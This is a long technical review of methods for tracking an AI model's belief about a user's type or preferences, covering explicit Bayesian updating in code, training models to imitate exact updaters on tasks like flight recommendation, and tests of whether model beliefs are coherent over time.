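Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the formula with a game in which the target is a man born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" divides the candidates about evenly, so the first term is 0.97. The answer for each candidate is clear, so the second term is 0.17 and the gain is 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" also has an unpredictable answer, with a first term of 0.89. But the answer would be nearly as unpredictable if the target were known, so the second term is 0.88 and the gain is only 0.01 bits. A method that used only the first term would rate the two questions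 almost equally.

In the tutor's choice of lesson, information gain differs from the value of information. At a belief of 0.75, the tutor's second question has an expected gain of about 0.10 bits but no value for choosing the lesson, because the story remains the best choice whatever the user answers. A program that maximized information gain would keep asking such questions until it ran out of turns, which is sensible in a guessing game but can make a user impatient.

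The table shows how often GPT-4o found the target within 20 questions, with 100 targets in each set. In the last column, the scoring formula is the same but uses the model's raw in-context beliefs, without the filter.

| Targets | Plain prompting | BED-LLM | First term of the formula only | BED-LLM with raw in-context beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 93% | 88% | 25% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 86% | 64% | 52% |
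| Things | 34% | 64% | 49% | 19% |

BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting across all the set-ups tested. The last column is strong evidence for checking beliefs outside the model, because with raw in-context beliefs the same formula did worse than plain prompting on two of the three sets. This is presumably because it chose questions to separate candidates that earlier answers had already ruled out. The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

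BED-LLM also improved film recommendations for 200 simulated users after five multiple-choice questions, but by less. The program had to infer a paragraph describing each user's taste, and plain prompting was more competitive on this task. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the model playing the user came from a different family than the model asking the questions. This is encouraging because real users won't answer exactly as any model predicts.

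### Exact updates over a fixed list of personas

Wang and colleagues apply Bayes' rule in full, keeping the graded weights that BED-LLM's filter discards. Their list contains 2,058 personas, each based on a real American who had answered more than 500 survey questions. GPT-5-mini estimated how each persona would answer 91 questions about values, each with four possible answers. The program uses these stored estimates to compute the exact posterior after each answer.

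One test of the method used real respondents to an international survey. The program could ask up to 86 questions and had to predict the answers to the other five. Its predictions were scored by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Lower is better, and giving four answers equal probability scores 1.386. With 20 well-chosen questions, the same for everyone, the method scored 0.977. The best of four conventional adaptive tests scored 1.015 after 20 questions, although all four used questions calibrated on data from more than 70,000 people.

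After all 86 questions, however, the score had worsened to 0.998. An exact updater with a correct user model should on average predict better with more evidence, and it did when Wang and colleagues simulated respondents from the personas. They attribute the decline among real people to errors in the user model. Choosing each question based on the current belief worked best over the first few questions, but it could lead the updater to settle on the wrong group of personas and use the remaining questions to refine that mistaken belief.

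The results depended heavily on the quality of the likelihoods. In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced each estimated distribution with a cruder one that put 90% on the persona's most likely answer and split the rest evenly among the other three. Each time a persona's most likely answer matched the respondent's, its odds rose by a factor of 27 against any persona whose most likely answer did not. After 86 questions the log loss was 1.472, which is worse than guessing evenly. The arithmetic was still exact, so the error came from the overconfident likelihoods.

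### One turn of HyperTrace

A fixed list of personas can't grow to fit an unusual user. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps five hypotheses about the user in plain language and rewrites them as the conversation proceeds. The user sees several answers to each message and picks one. The model first votes five times on whether the choice is evidence of the user's preferences, and the program skips the turn if most votes are no. It skipped about half the turns in one dataset, often because they were greetings or because one answer was better than the others.

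If the turn passes, the model revises or replaces each hypothesis in light of the new choice. It then scores how much a user who fitted each hypothesis would like each answer. A fixed formula, the Bradley–Terry choice rule, turns these scores into the probability that such a user would pick answer i:

P(pick i) = exp(Uᵢ) / Σ exp(Uⱼ), summed over all the answers j,

where Uᵢ is the score of answer i. The program multiplies each hypothesis's old weight by the probability of the user's actual choice and rescales the weights to sum to one.

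Suppose, with invented scores, that the user picks the shortest of three answers. Under "prefers concise details", the model scores the short, medium and long answers 2, 1 and 0, which gives the user's choice a probability of 0.67. Under "prefers broad explanations", the scores are reversed and the probability is 0.09. The other three hypotheses concern tone, and under each of them the model scores all three answers equally. If all five hypotheses start with a weight of 0.2, "concise" rises to 0.38, "broad" falls to 0.05 and the others each fall to 0.19.

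When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program resamples, drawing a new set of five in proportion to the weights. Strong hypotheses may then appear twice, and weak ones may disappear. The program merges hypotheses that are nearly identical and fills the free places with hypotheses about preferences the others do not cover. At the end of a session, it saves the results to a longer-term memory sorted by topic.

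Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 users from each of two datasets. After 20 turns, it predicted the user's choice 61% of the time on PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations and ratings. The best competing method, a running summary of the user's preferences, was right 54% of the time. On the simulated users of PersonaMem-v2, the figures were 38% and 30%. When they withheld 80% of the choices on PRISM, HyperTrace still led by 56% to 46%.

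These results show that the method is useful, but not that its weights are correct. The model rewrites a hypothesis to fit the latest choice, and the program then rewards the hypothesis for predicting that same choice, which counts the evidence twice. A hypothesis added late in a session is also never tested against the earlier choices, whereas BED-LLM checks each new candidate against the whole history. The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in the example would raise the likelihood ratio between "concise" and "broad" from about 7 to about 55, even though the user did nothing different. Shen and colleagues found that repeated scoring gave similar results, but say this consistency is not evidence of calibration.

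### An agent that outscored perfect information

Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, tracked hidden intentions in free conversation. They used SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations where two agents each have a private goal. Before the conversation, GPT-4o lists three to five intentions the partner might have and gives each a starting probability. After each of the partner's messages, GPT-4o estimates how likely that message would be under each intention. The program then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and adds them to the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that writes the agent's messages.

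The program also computes a confidence score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the belief's entropy to its maximum possible value. The tutor's confidence would be 0.19 at a belief of 0.75 and 0.66 at 0.94. The prompt encourages the agent to ask questions when confidence is low and to pursue its own goal when confidence is high.

Xia and colleagues report that tracking raised the overall score by 9.0% across all 90 scenarios and by 4.1% on the 14 hardest. Their published scores for the full set, 3.13 without tracking and 3.45 with it, imply a gain of 10.2%. The tracking agent also slightly outscored an agent that knew the partner's true intention (3.45 versus 3.38).

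An agent that knows its partner's true intention can always choose whatever an uncertain agent would have chosen, so if both made the best use of what they knew, the informed agent would not score lower on average. Either the small model used the true intention poorly, or the score rewards something besides knowing it. The informed agent scored higher on achieving its goal, with 7.62 against 7.32, and lower only on the overall score, which is an average of seven measures. One of those measures is how much the agent learns, and an agent that already knows its partner's intention has less reason to ask questions.

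Xia and colleagues credit the uncertainty itself, which they think encourages more exploration and flexibility. Another possibility is that the small model benefited from new guidance from GPT-4o at every turn. They did not test a version with the same guidance but scrambled probabilities, which could have distinguished between these explanations. They also do not report how often the tracker identified the right intention. The result supports giving an agent advice about its uncertainty, but it is weak evidence that the Bayesian update was accurate or even necessary.

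### Exact arithmetic on estimated inputs

The main objection to this approach is that the code's update is only as accurate as the likelihoods it receives, which a language model still estimates. Most of these systems also avoid the hardest case, free text. BED-LLM asks yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues use survey answers, and HyperTrace waits for the user to pick a response. Xia and colleagues accept free text, but they have GPT-4o rate how well a message fits an intention instead of computing the probability of its exact words. These ratings can stand in for likelihoods only if they are proportional to the true probabilities, and nobody has shown that they are.

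Multiplying likelihoods also assumes that replies are independent once the type is known, an assumption Wang and colleagues state explicitly. It is reasonable when the type determines nearly everything about the answers, as a celebrity's identity does. A learning style doesn't capture mood, talkativeness and much else that can affect several replies in the same way, so the code may treat several effects of one cause as separate evidence about the type.

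In principle, estimating each likelihood with the earlier conversation in view would fix this. Choudhury and colleagues tried it with BED-LLM, and the success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, including from 93% to 86% for GPT-4o on animals. They suggest that the extra context can disturb the model's estimates. A designer may therefore have to decide whether including the history or ignoring it does less harm to the likelihoods.

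The list of hypotheses may also omit the correct one. Xia and colleagues list the possible user intentions before the conversation starts, so an omission can persist to the end. BED-LLM and HyperTrace generate new hypotheses during the conversation, which helps only if the model produces the correct one.

Defenders of the approach can reply that people can inspect and correct each part. Wang and colleagues found that many of their personas rarely matched real respondents, so they estimated a new prior from survey data and left the likelihoods unchanged. Because HyperTrace's hypotheses were ordinary sentences, Shen and colleagues could see one of its errors and trace it to a single turn. A simulated user did not want the system to remember an interest in classic African literature. HyperTrace did not save that interest, but it saved a closely related hypothesis about postcolonial literature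 from the same turn.

Explicit code also makes it easier to see when an update labelled Bayesian follows a different rule. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) estimates people's views from the arguments they exchange with an AI assistant. In its worked example, the views that fit a new argument have a total probability of 0.11, and the argument has a probability of 0.9. The paper's formula raises the total to 0.9 whatever it was before. If 0.9 and 0.1 were the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, the total would rise only to about 0.53. The formula may still suit the paper's problem, and it outperformed earlier methods on data from 184 people, but it gives earlier evidence much less influence than Bayes' rule would. This is visible in the equation, whereas finding the same behaviour inside a language model would take experiments.

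This defence is stronger on finding errors than on fixing them, because seeing a likelihood does not reveal its correct value. Wang and colleagues tried making all their likelihoods sharper and then softer, and both changes generally made predictions worse. They suggest learning a correction from a small amount of real data, which is feasible for a survey with thousands of respondents. A tutor meeting a child for the first time would have to rely on corrections learned from other children.

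### The cost in model calls

With 15 candidates and 15 possible questions, BED-LLM needs 225 answer distributions to choose one question, plus the checks against earlier answers. Playing all 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting. Using fewer candidates could save some of this time, since in one example ten candidates gave the same ranking of questions as 85.

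HyperTrace cost 2.8 cents per turn with GPT-5, or about 56 cents for a 20-turn conversation. Sending the simpler steps to a cheaper model cut the cost to 1.3 cents per turn but lowered accuracy on PRISM from 61% to 59%. Without the check that skips uninformative turns, the cost rose to 4.1 cents per turn and accuracy fell to 51%.

Wang and colleagues make all their model calls in advance, to get an estimate for each of about 187,000 pairs of persona and question. The program then makes no model calls while it questions a user. Updating the beliefs and choosing the questions for 17,692 people took about 40 minutes on a laptop, or roughly a seventh of a second per person. This method requires knowing every question and every possible answer beforehand, so it would not work for a tutor that lets the child reply freely.

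## The case for training the model to approximate the update

Updating the belief in outside code takes many model calls per turn, unless the designer knows every question and answer in advance. Training does most of that work before the lesson. The designer gives a language model thousands of example conversations, each paired with the conclusions to draw from it, and adjusts the model's weights until it draws similar conclusions. During the lesson, the model reads the child's free text once and outputs a belief. Nobody has to list the possible replies or estimate how likely each type of child is to write a given sentence.

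### Why log loss favours the posterior

Suppose the tutor's designers have a large collection of lesson transcripts, each with a label for the child's true type. They train a classifier, which here means a model that reads a conversation and outputs a probability for each type, and they score it by log loss. Many transcripts may contain the same opening conversation, s. Over those transcripts, the average loss is

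loss at s = H[p(u | s)] + KL[p(u | s) ‖ q(u | s)],

where p(u | s) is the share of them that come from type u, and q(u | s) is the probability the classifier gives to that type. The first term is the entropy of the true shares, which the classifier cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest exactly when the classifier outputs p(u | s). By Bayes' rule, that share is the posterior, with the training collection supplying both the prior and the likelihoods.

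If half of all transcripts come from story learners, then story learners account for 15 in 16 of the transcripts that contain the tutor's two replies. A classifier that outputs 0.94 for "story" on these transcripts has an average loss of 0.34 bits. An output of 0.75 raises the loss to 0.51 bits, and an overconfident 0.99 raises it to 0.43 bits.

The argument resembles the one about pretraining, but the incentive is more direct. A text predictor's belief about an author affects its loss only through the next words, and in the child's second reply it could change the loss by only 0.03 bits. Here the loss scores the belief itself, and moving the belief from 0.75 to 0.94 lowers the loss by 0.18 bits.

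Dialogue researchers trained belief trackers this way before large language models existed. Liu and Lane (2017), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking*, trained a network on labelled conversations about finding a restaurant. After each turn, the network output a distribution over the area, type of food and price range the user wanted. When it worked from a speech recogniser's output, its top guesses were right on all three 73% of the time. That score is based only on the top guesses, so it doesn't measure whether the network's probabilities were accurate.

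With a different training signal, the model may not learn to approximate the update. If the tutor's classifier earned 1 point for naming the right type and 0 for the wrong one, it would score best after the two replies by always answering "story". Reporting the remaining 1-in-16 chance of another type would not raise its score. For this reason, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that right-or-wrong rewards lead to overconfidence. It recommends training directly on a proper scoring rule wherever the correct labels are available. A proper scoring rule, such as log loss, gives the best average score only when the stated probabilities match the true ones.

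### Different users and unfamiliar conversations

The classifier's prior is the mix of types in its training data, which may differ from the mix among the tutor's pupils. If children of each type talk the same way in both groups, only the prior has changed, and ordinary code can swap the old one for the new:

b_new(u) ∝ b(u) · p_new(u) / p_train(u).

Here b(u) is the classifier's output, p_train(u) is the share of type u in the training data, and p_new(u) is its share among the new users. Dividing by p_train(u) removes the old prior from the posterior, and multiplying by p_new(u) inserts the new one.

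Suppose story learners made up half the training data but are only 20% of the tutor's pupils. The classifier's 0.94 corresponds to odds of 15:1. The correction multiplies the "story" side by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the "hands-on" side by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which reduces the odds to 3.75:1 and the belief to 0.79. An exact updater that started from 0.2 reached the same number. The designers need a decent estimate of the new shares to make this correction, and it cannot restore a type missing from the training data.

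There is no such formula for the second gap in the guarantee. Log loss is an average over training conversations, so a conversation that never occurs in training has no effect on it. If no child in the training conversations answers every question with a joke, two classifiers that both reach the lowest possible loss could output 0.9 and 0.1 for a child who does.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, ran into a version of this problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program on several puzzles, including a word-guessing game in which the model writes out the remaining candidates after each guess. Training cut the average number of guesses from 32 to 3.4. But the program's lists were always correct, so the training data had no examples of recovering from a mistake. In seven of 400 test games, the model dropped the secret word from its list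 and then repeated one guess until it ran out of attempts.

Transcripts of real lessons also don't record the child's true type, which is a practical difficulty. Simulated users have known types, and a program can compute the exact posterior for simple ones.

### Imitating an exact updater

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built such a test around booking flights. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. A user type assigns each of these four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price, for example, means a strong preference for cheap flights. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 types, excluding the user who is indifferent to all four features.

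A conversation has five rounds. In each one, the assistant recommends one of three flights, and the user then reveals the right choice. Simulated users always pick the flight with the highest score, which is the weighted sum of its feature values.

The exact updater, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 types the same probability. The likelihood of a choice is 1 for every type that would make it and 0 for the rest, so each round eliminates some types and leaves the others equally probable. The assistant averages the weights of the surviving types and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average.

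After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of three flights. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It fell short of 100% because five choices usually leave several user types plausible.

Language models without special training did much worse. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception, rising from 45% to 58%. People who played the assistant for a sample of the simulated users went from 39% to 47%. An earlier abstract on the same task, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, also reported that Gemma 2's performance stayed constant as it received more information.

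Gemma still scored 37% after 30 rounds, so more evidence did not fix the problem. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score only to 39%. It also did worse on users whose preferences were far from its initial assumptions, as expected of a model that barely updates its prior.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each user type. In one version, called Bayesian teaching, the models learned to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations. In the other, they learned to reproduce those of an oracle that knew the user's weights and always recommended the right flight. Training took about an hour per model. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds, including on two tasks the models had not trained on.

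| Task | Model | Untrained | Oracle-taught | Bayesian-taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
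| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

### Why educated guesses teach more than right answers

Surprisingly, training a model on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong, works better than training it on the oracle's, which are always right. Qiu and colleagues suggest that imitating best guesses teaches a model to maintain uncertainty. The structure of the data suggests a more mechanical explanation. Two users can make the same choices in the first two rounds and still want different flights in the third. The oracle recommends a different flight to each, using knowledge that isn't in the conversation, so the model is trained on conflicting answers to what looks like the same question. The Bayesian Assistant uses only the conversation, so its recommendation reflects the evidence so far, even when the user wanted a different flight.

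Two control experiments with Gemma rule out simpler explanations for the gain from Bayesian teaching. The first tested whether occasional wrong answers help by preventing the model from memorising its training data. When the oracle recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, the trained model reached only 45%. The second tested whether the gain came from the Bayesian Assistant's prior, which matched the even mix of simulated users. When the assistant instead started from Gemma's own lopsided prior, the trained model scored 71%, and with the opposite of that prior it scored 66%. A bad prior therefore lowered the score by up to 10 points, much less than the 39 points that Bayesian teaching added.

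The log-loss argument implies that a model taught by the oracle, given unlimited data and perfect training, would learn how often users with a given history pick each flight, which is enough to recommend well. The oracle's disadvantage would then come from noise in the training examples and should shrink as the data grows. Qiu and colleagues used more training examples and saw no significant improvement, so noise may not fully explain the disadvantage.

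Li and colleagues found another case in which training on the more accurate program gave worse results. In one of their puzzles, the model has to work out hidden logic circuits by testing them 18 times. Two Bayesian programs, one exact and one slightly approximate, both solved every puzzle. Models trained on the exact program's questions and answers solved 64%, compared with 92% for those trained on the approximate program's. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact program was harder to imitate because it chose less predictably among equally good questions. But on a film recommendation task, where the approximation was looser, models trained on the more accurate program did better.

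### How far the skill transfers

The flight task doesn't need a language model, since the Bayesian Assistant is ordinary code and scores higher. Bayesian teaching is useful only if the skill carries over to tasks where nobody can write the exact updater.

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance, price, rating and amenities as the features. Web shopping differs more from the flight task because it uses real products with text descriptions, and each user wants particular attributes, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Bayesian-taught models scored 69% to 73% on web shopping, while models trained directly on it scored 81% to 84%.

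Part of this improvement has little to do with Bayes' rule, since the oracle-taught models also improved on web shopping. Both kinds of training give a model practice at using a customer's past choices to pick one of several options. Qwen gained 26 points from Bayesian teaching and 23 from oracle teaching, so the exact updater contributed little. Gemma gained 19 and 7, which is better evidence that something specific to Bayesian teaching transferred.

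Li and colleagues saw no useful transfer when they trained models on two of their three tasks (circuits, films and word guessing) and evaluated them on the third. Success on the new task stayed about the same as without training. On circuits, the training did harm. The untrained model's tests happened to be enough to identify the circuit in 46% of puzzles, but after training on films and words the figure was 5%.

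These results are compatible, because hotels resemble flights much more than logic circuits resemble films. Li and colleagues also required their models to choose the questions, whereas a flight assistant only has to interpret the user's choices. In every task to which the flight training transferred, the user still gave feedback on a short list of options, but a tutor has to learn from whatever the child decides to say. Training on flights might make a model a better tutor, but these experiments give little reason to expect it.

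### Stating the belief and letting a program choose

To recommend a flight, the model must work out the user's weights and then apply them to the options. Untrained Gemma did poorly at both. Even when Qiu and colleagues put the Bayesian Assistant's own estimate of the user's preferences in the prompt, Gemma recommended the right flight only 38% of the time.

They therefore tested a hybrid. After each round, the simulated user asks the model about each of the four features, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" The experimenters read the probability the model gives to each number and treat the answers as independent. A program then chooses the flight using the Bayesian Assistant's rule. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy of the model's own choice, followed by the accuracy of the program's.

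| Model | Untrained | Oracle-taught | Bayesian-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 48 | 61 → 64 | 76 → 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 → 47 | 62 → 66 | 75 → 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 34 | 53 → 36 | 68 → 36 |

The program helped untrained Gemma and Llama, as well as GPT-4.1 Mini (42% to 50%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (51% to 57%). After Bayesian teaching, the program did slightly worse than the models' own choices. The hybrid also carries a risk, because training greatly improved Qwen's flight choices but left its stated beliefs almost useless. A designer who relied on those beliefs would have lost nearly all the benefit of training.

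Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma to state the user type that the Bayesian Assistant considered most probable, without training it to recommend flights. When the program chose flights using Gemma's stated type, accuracy rose to 79%, 2 points below the exact updater. Gemma's own choices were right only 55% of the time. After training on both tasks, Gemma chose correctly 78% of the time and the program 79%.

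The film task from Li and colleagues gives similar evidence. Their models ask a simulated user to compare pairs of films and then recommend one of 40 others. A model trained only on the Bayesian program's questions and recommendations found the user's favourite 8.5% of the time. Giving it the program's better questions did not help, but applying exact inference to the answers it had gathered raised the figure to 30.5%. The model had therefore collected useful evidence but could not do the calculation. When training also taught the model to write out its estimate of the user's tastes and a score for each film, it found the favourite 34.5% of the time without outside help, compared with 41% for the program it imitated.

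For a tutor with two user types and two lessons, a program could easily do the final calculation. Writing the belief down would still let the designers inspect it and apply the prior correction.

### Same choices, different beliefs

Qiu and colleagues report that the Bayesian-taught models made the same choice as the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time. But different beliefs can lead to the same choice. Suppose that after the child's two replies, one tutor puts the probability that the child is a story learner at 0.75, and another puts it at the correct 0.94. Both choose the story lesson. If the designers then correct for a group in which only 20% are story learners, the first tutor's probability falls to 0.43 and the second's to 0.79, and they choose different lessons.

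Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for the beliefs inside the same trained models with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations. In the last round, the Bayesian-taught Gemma agreed with the exact assistant's choice 84% of the time, and the oracle-taught Gemma 69%. The belief decoded from the Bayesian-taught model just before that choice had an average divergence of 0.25 from the exact belief, compared with 0.40 for the oracle-taught model. A perfect match would score 0, and a belief spread evenly over the possible weights would score between 0.6 and 0.8. The Bayesian-taught model's decoded belief was therefore much closer to the exact one than an even spread would be, but still some distance from it, although a linear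 probe can miss information that a more complex probe would find.

When a program chose flights from the Bayesian-taught model's decoded beliefs, agreement with the exact assistant rose only from 84% to 86%. The model was already choosing about as well as its beliefs allowed, so most of the remaining error lay in the beliefs. For the oracle-taught model, the program raised agreement from 69% to 78%. Qwen was less consistent with the exact assistant than Gemma or Llama.

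The probabilities the models gave their chosen flights also looked too high. The Bayesian-taught Gemma gave its choice an average probability of 0.74, while the exact assistant gave its own choice 0.46. But the 0.46 depends on an adjustable setting in the formula that converts scores into probabilities, so it isn't the chance that the user wants the flight. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, though a rough one because it was measured on different flights. In those earlier tests, the Bayesian-taught Gemma was right 76% of the time, close to its average probability of 0.74. The oracle-taught model gave its choices an average probability of 0.72 and was right 61% of the time.

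Bayesian teaching does not train a model to reproduce the assistant's uncertainty. The training target is the single flight that the assistant recommends, and log loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that flight. The guarantee about posteriors applies when the labels are the users' true types, or when the target is the whole distribution. Qiu and colleagues suggest supervising the distributions directly as a next step. Results on the circuit puzzle give some encouragement. Li and colleagues trained models to write out their beliefs, and the better model's final probability for each hidden value was within 0.005 of the exact one, on average. But by then the model's tests had almost always determined the answer, so there was little uncertainty left to estimate.

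### Newer and larger models

The untrained models that Qiu and colleagues tested are now well behind the best available, but newer small models also score low on the flight task without training. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, ran the task on Gemma4-4B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, with up to 25 interactions per user. Without training, the models scored only 40% to 42%. Prompting them to write and revise hypotheses about the user raised that to between 42% and 48%.

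Training helped far more, and it did not require an exact updater. Hwang and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions it makes when it can also see the user's next message. The simplest version scored between 62% and 74%, and the best result was 76%, for Qwen3.5-9B with written hypotheses. That equals the Bayesian-taught Gemma's score, though from longer conversations. The next message reveals the right flight, so this teacher, like the oracle, has access to the right answer. Its success suggests that the oracle's weak results may be partly due to how the training examples presented that answer. The test measured only recommendations, and a model can recommend well without an accurate posterior.

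None of these studies trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues tested their trained models on real people, whose choices often conflicted with their stated preferences, but left open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models or models that learn to reason in words before they answer. Some evidence suggests that larger models infer more on their own. In the film-rating test from Samanta and colleagues, larger untrained models assigned increasing probability to the correct user type as ratings accumulated, but did not reliably use that belief to predict the user's next rating.

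## Whether the model holds one belief about the user and acts on it

A probability read out of a model, such as "story 0.94", is related to what the model does next only if the model has something like a single belief about the child, so that the probability it states, the replies it expects and the lesson it chooses all agree. Designers usually assume that this relation holds. If it doesn't, they may be monitoring or correcting a number that has little influence on the lesson. Researchers have tested the assumption by checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another and whether its choices match its beliefs.

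### A forecast that should not drift

Suppose the tutor's pupil chooses between a story and a building project every day. Story learners choose the story 80% of the time, hands-on learners choose it 20% of the time, and the child's type never changes. The choices are then exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. If both types are equally likely at first, the sequences "story, story, project" and "project, story, story" each have a probability of 0.08.

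After the child has chosen one story, the belief in "story" is 0.8, and the tutor should forecast another story tomorrow with probability 0.68. To forecast the day after tomorrow, the tutor could imagine tomorrow's choice first. With probability 0.68 the child picks the story, and the forecast for the following day rises to 0.76. With probability 0.32 the child picks the project, and the forecast falls to 0.50. The average is 0.68 again, because an imagined choice contains no news about the child. This is the martingale property:

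p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ),

where Z₁ to Zₙ are the choices seen so far and k is any number of steps ahead.

Suppose a language model updates too strongly on the imagined story and forecasts 0.85 instead of 0.76. Its average forecast for the day after tomorrow is then 0.74, which is six points higher than before, although nobody has observed anything.

If a user's choices are independent given the user's type, an updater that follows Bayes' rule must make the same forecast for next week as for tomorrow. The probability of a sequence of choices given the type is then a product, which doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Averaging over the types preserves this, so the choices are exchangeable. The argument holds for any prior and any likelihoods. A model that departs from one particular exact posterior might have a different prior, but no prior can explain a forecast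 that drifts between tomorrow and next week.

Passing the test proves much less. A model that forecasts 0.5 every day, whatever the child does, never drifts and never learns.

Replies in a real conversation are not exchangeable, because each one answers a different message, but a version of the property still holds. The tutor's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it would hold after each possible reply, weighted by how likely it thinks each reply is. At a belief of 0.75, the second question in the earlier example has a 0.4 chance of raising the belief to 0.94 and a 0.6 chance of lowering it to 0.63, which average to 0.75.

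### Models that imagine more data

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) introduced this test for language models. They describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a headache trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The forecast for any patient should be the same whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first. If it isn't, the company's decision could depend on an arbitrary order.

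Falck and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler data. In one, they gave a model 50 flips of a biased coin, had it generate more, and checked whether the drift stayed within the range expected of an exact updater. Over 25 generated flips, it mostly stayed within that range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models fell outside it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about symptoms and diseases. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

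The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and long sequences are a harsh test. Falck and colleagues point out that at each step, a model may have a small chance of going off task entirely. If that chance is 1%, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 steps is 63%. They used fairly short sequences and removed outliers for this reason, but a failure at 100 steps is still weaker evidence about a model's belief than a failure at 25.

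*From Drift to Coherence* moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions and to two newer small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The experimenters had each model answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in its context, and read the exact probability of each option at every step. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with a few independently sampled answers reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones.

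The paper's own accuracy figures cast doubt on its interpretation of the settled distribution as a true belief that the model cannot reach at once. On a test of common sense, Llama picked the right option 78% of the time when it answered once in the normal way. When it answered repeatedly over a long run, without sampled answers to start from, its most frequent answer was right only 50% of the time. It had apparently settled on something other than the belief behind its normal answer. Starting with five sampled answers restored the accuracy to 78%.

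Less drift did not always mean better calibration either. On a set of science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 for normal answers. The fine-tuned model's gap was 0.19 with one sampled answer in the prompt and 0.08 with five.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the version of the property that suits conversation in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a disease, then for the probability of another fact about the patient, and then for the probability of the disease given each possible value of that fact. The average of the last set, weighted by the probability of each value, should equal the first answer. The models typically missed this equality by much more than a simple statistical predictor trained on the data, and none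 was consistently best. So the incoherence that Falck and colleagues found persisted in larger models that reason before they answer, at least when the beliefs are stated as numbers.

### Four ways to read a belief

Both of the newer tests depend on how the experimenters measured the model's belief. *From Drift to Coherence* used output probabilities, and Yamin and colleagues used numbers the model stated. Researchers also measure beliefs by fitting linear probes to a model's activations or by inferring them from its choices.

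| Readout | What the researcher does | What it requires | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Asks the model for a number or a type | Only the model's text | The written answer may leave out information or follow a habit |
| Output probabilities | Lists the types as options and reads the probability of each | The model's word probabilities | The model may favour a letter or position |
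| Linear probe | Fits a formula from activations to known types | Activations and labelled examples | The formula may use information that the model itself never uses |
| Choices | Offers decisions with different stakes and infers the belief behind them | Many decisions about the same user | Bad decisions look like bad beliefs |

The researcher has to vary the rewards to infer the tutor's belief from its choices. Suppose a well-matched story lesson is worth 10 points and a well-matched hands-on lesson is worth 30. The tutor should then choose the story only if its belief in "story" is above 0.75. With equal rewards, the threshold is 0.5. If the tutor chooses the story when the rewards are equal but not when the hands-on lesson is worth more, its choices imply a belief between 0.5 and 0.75.

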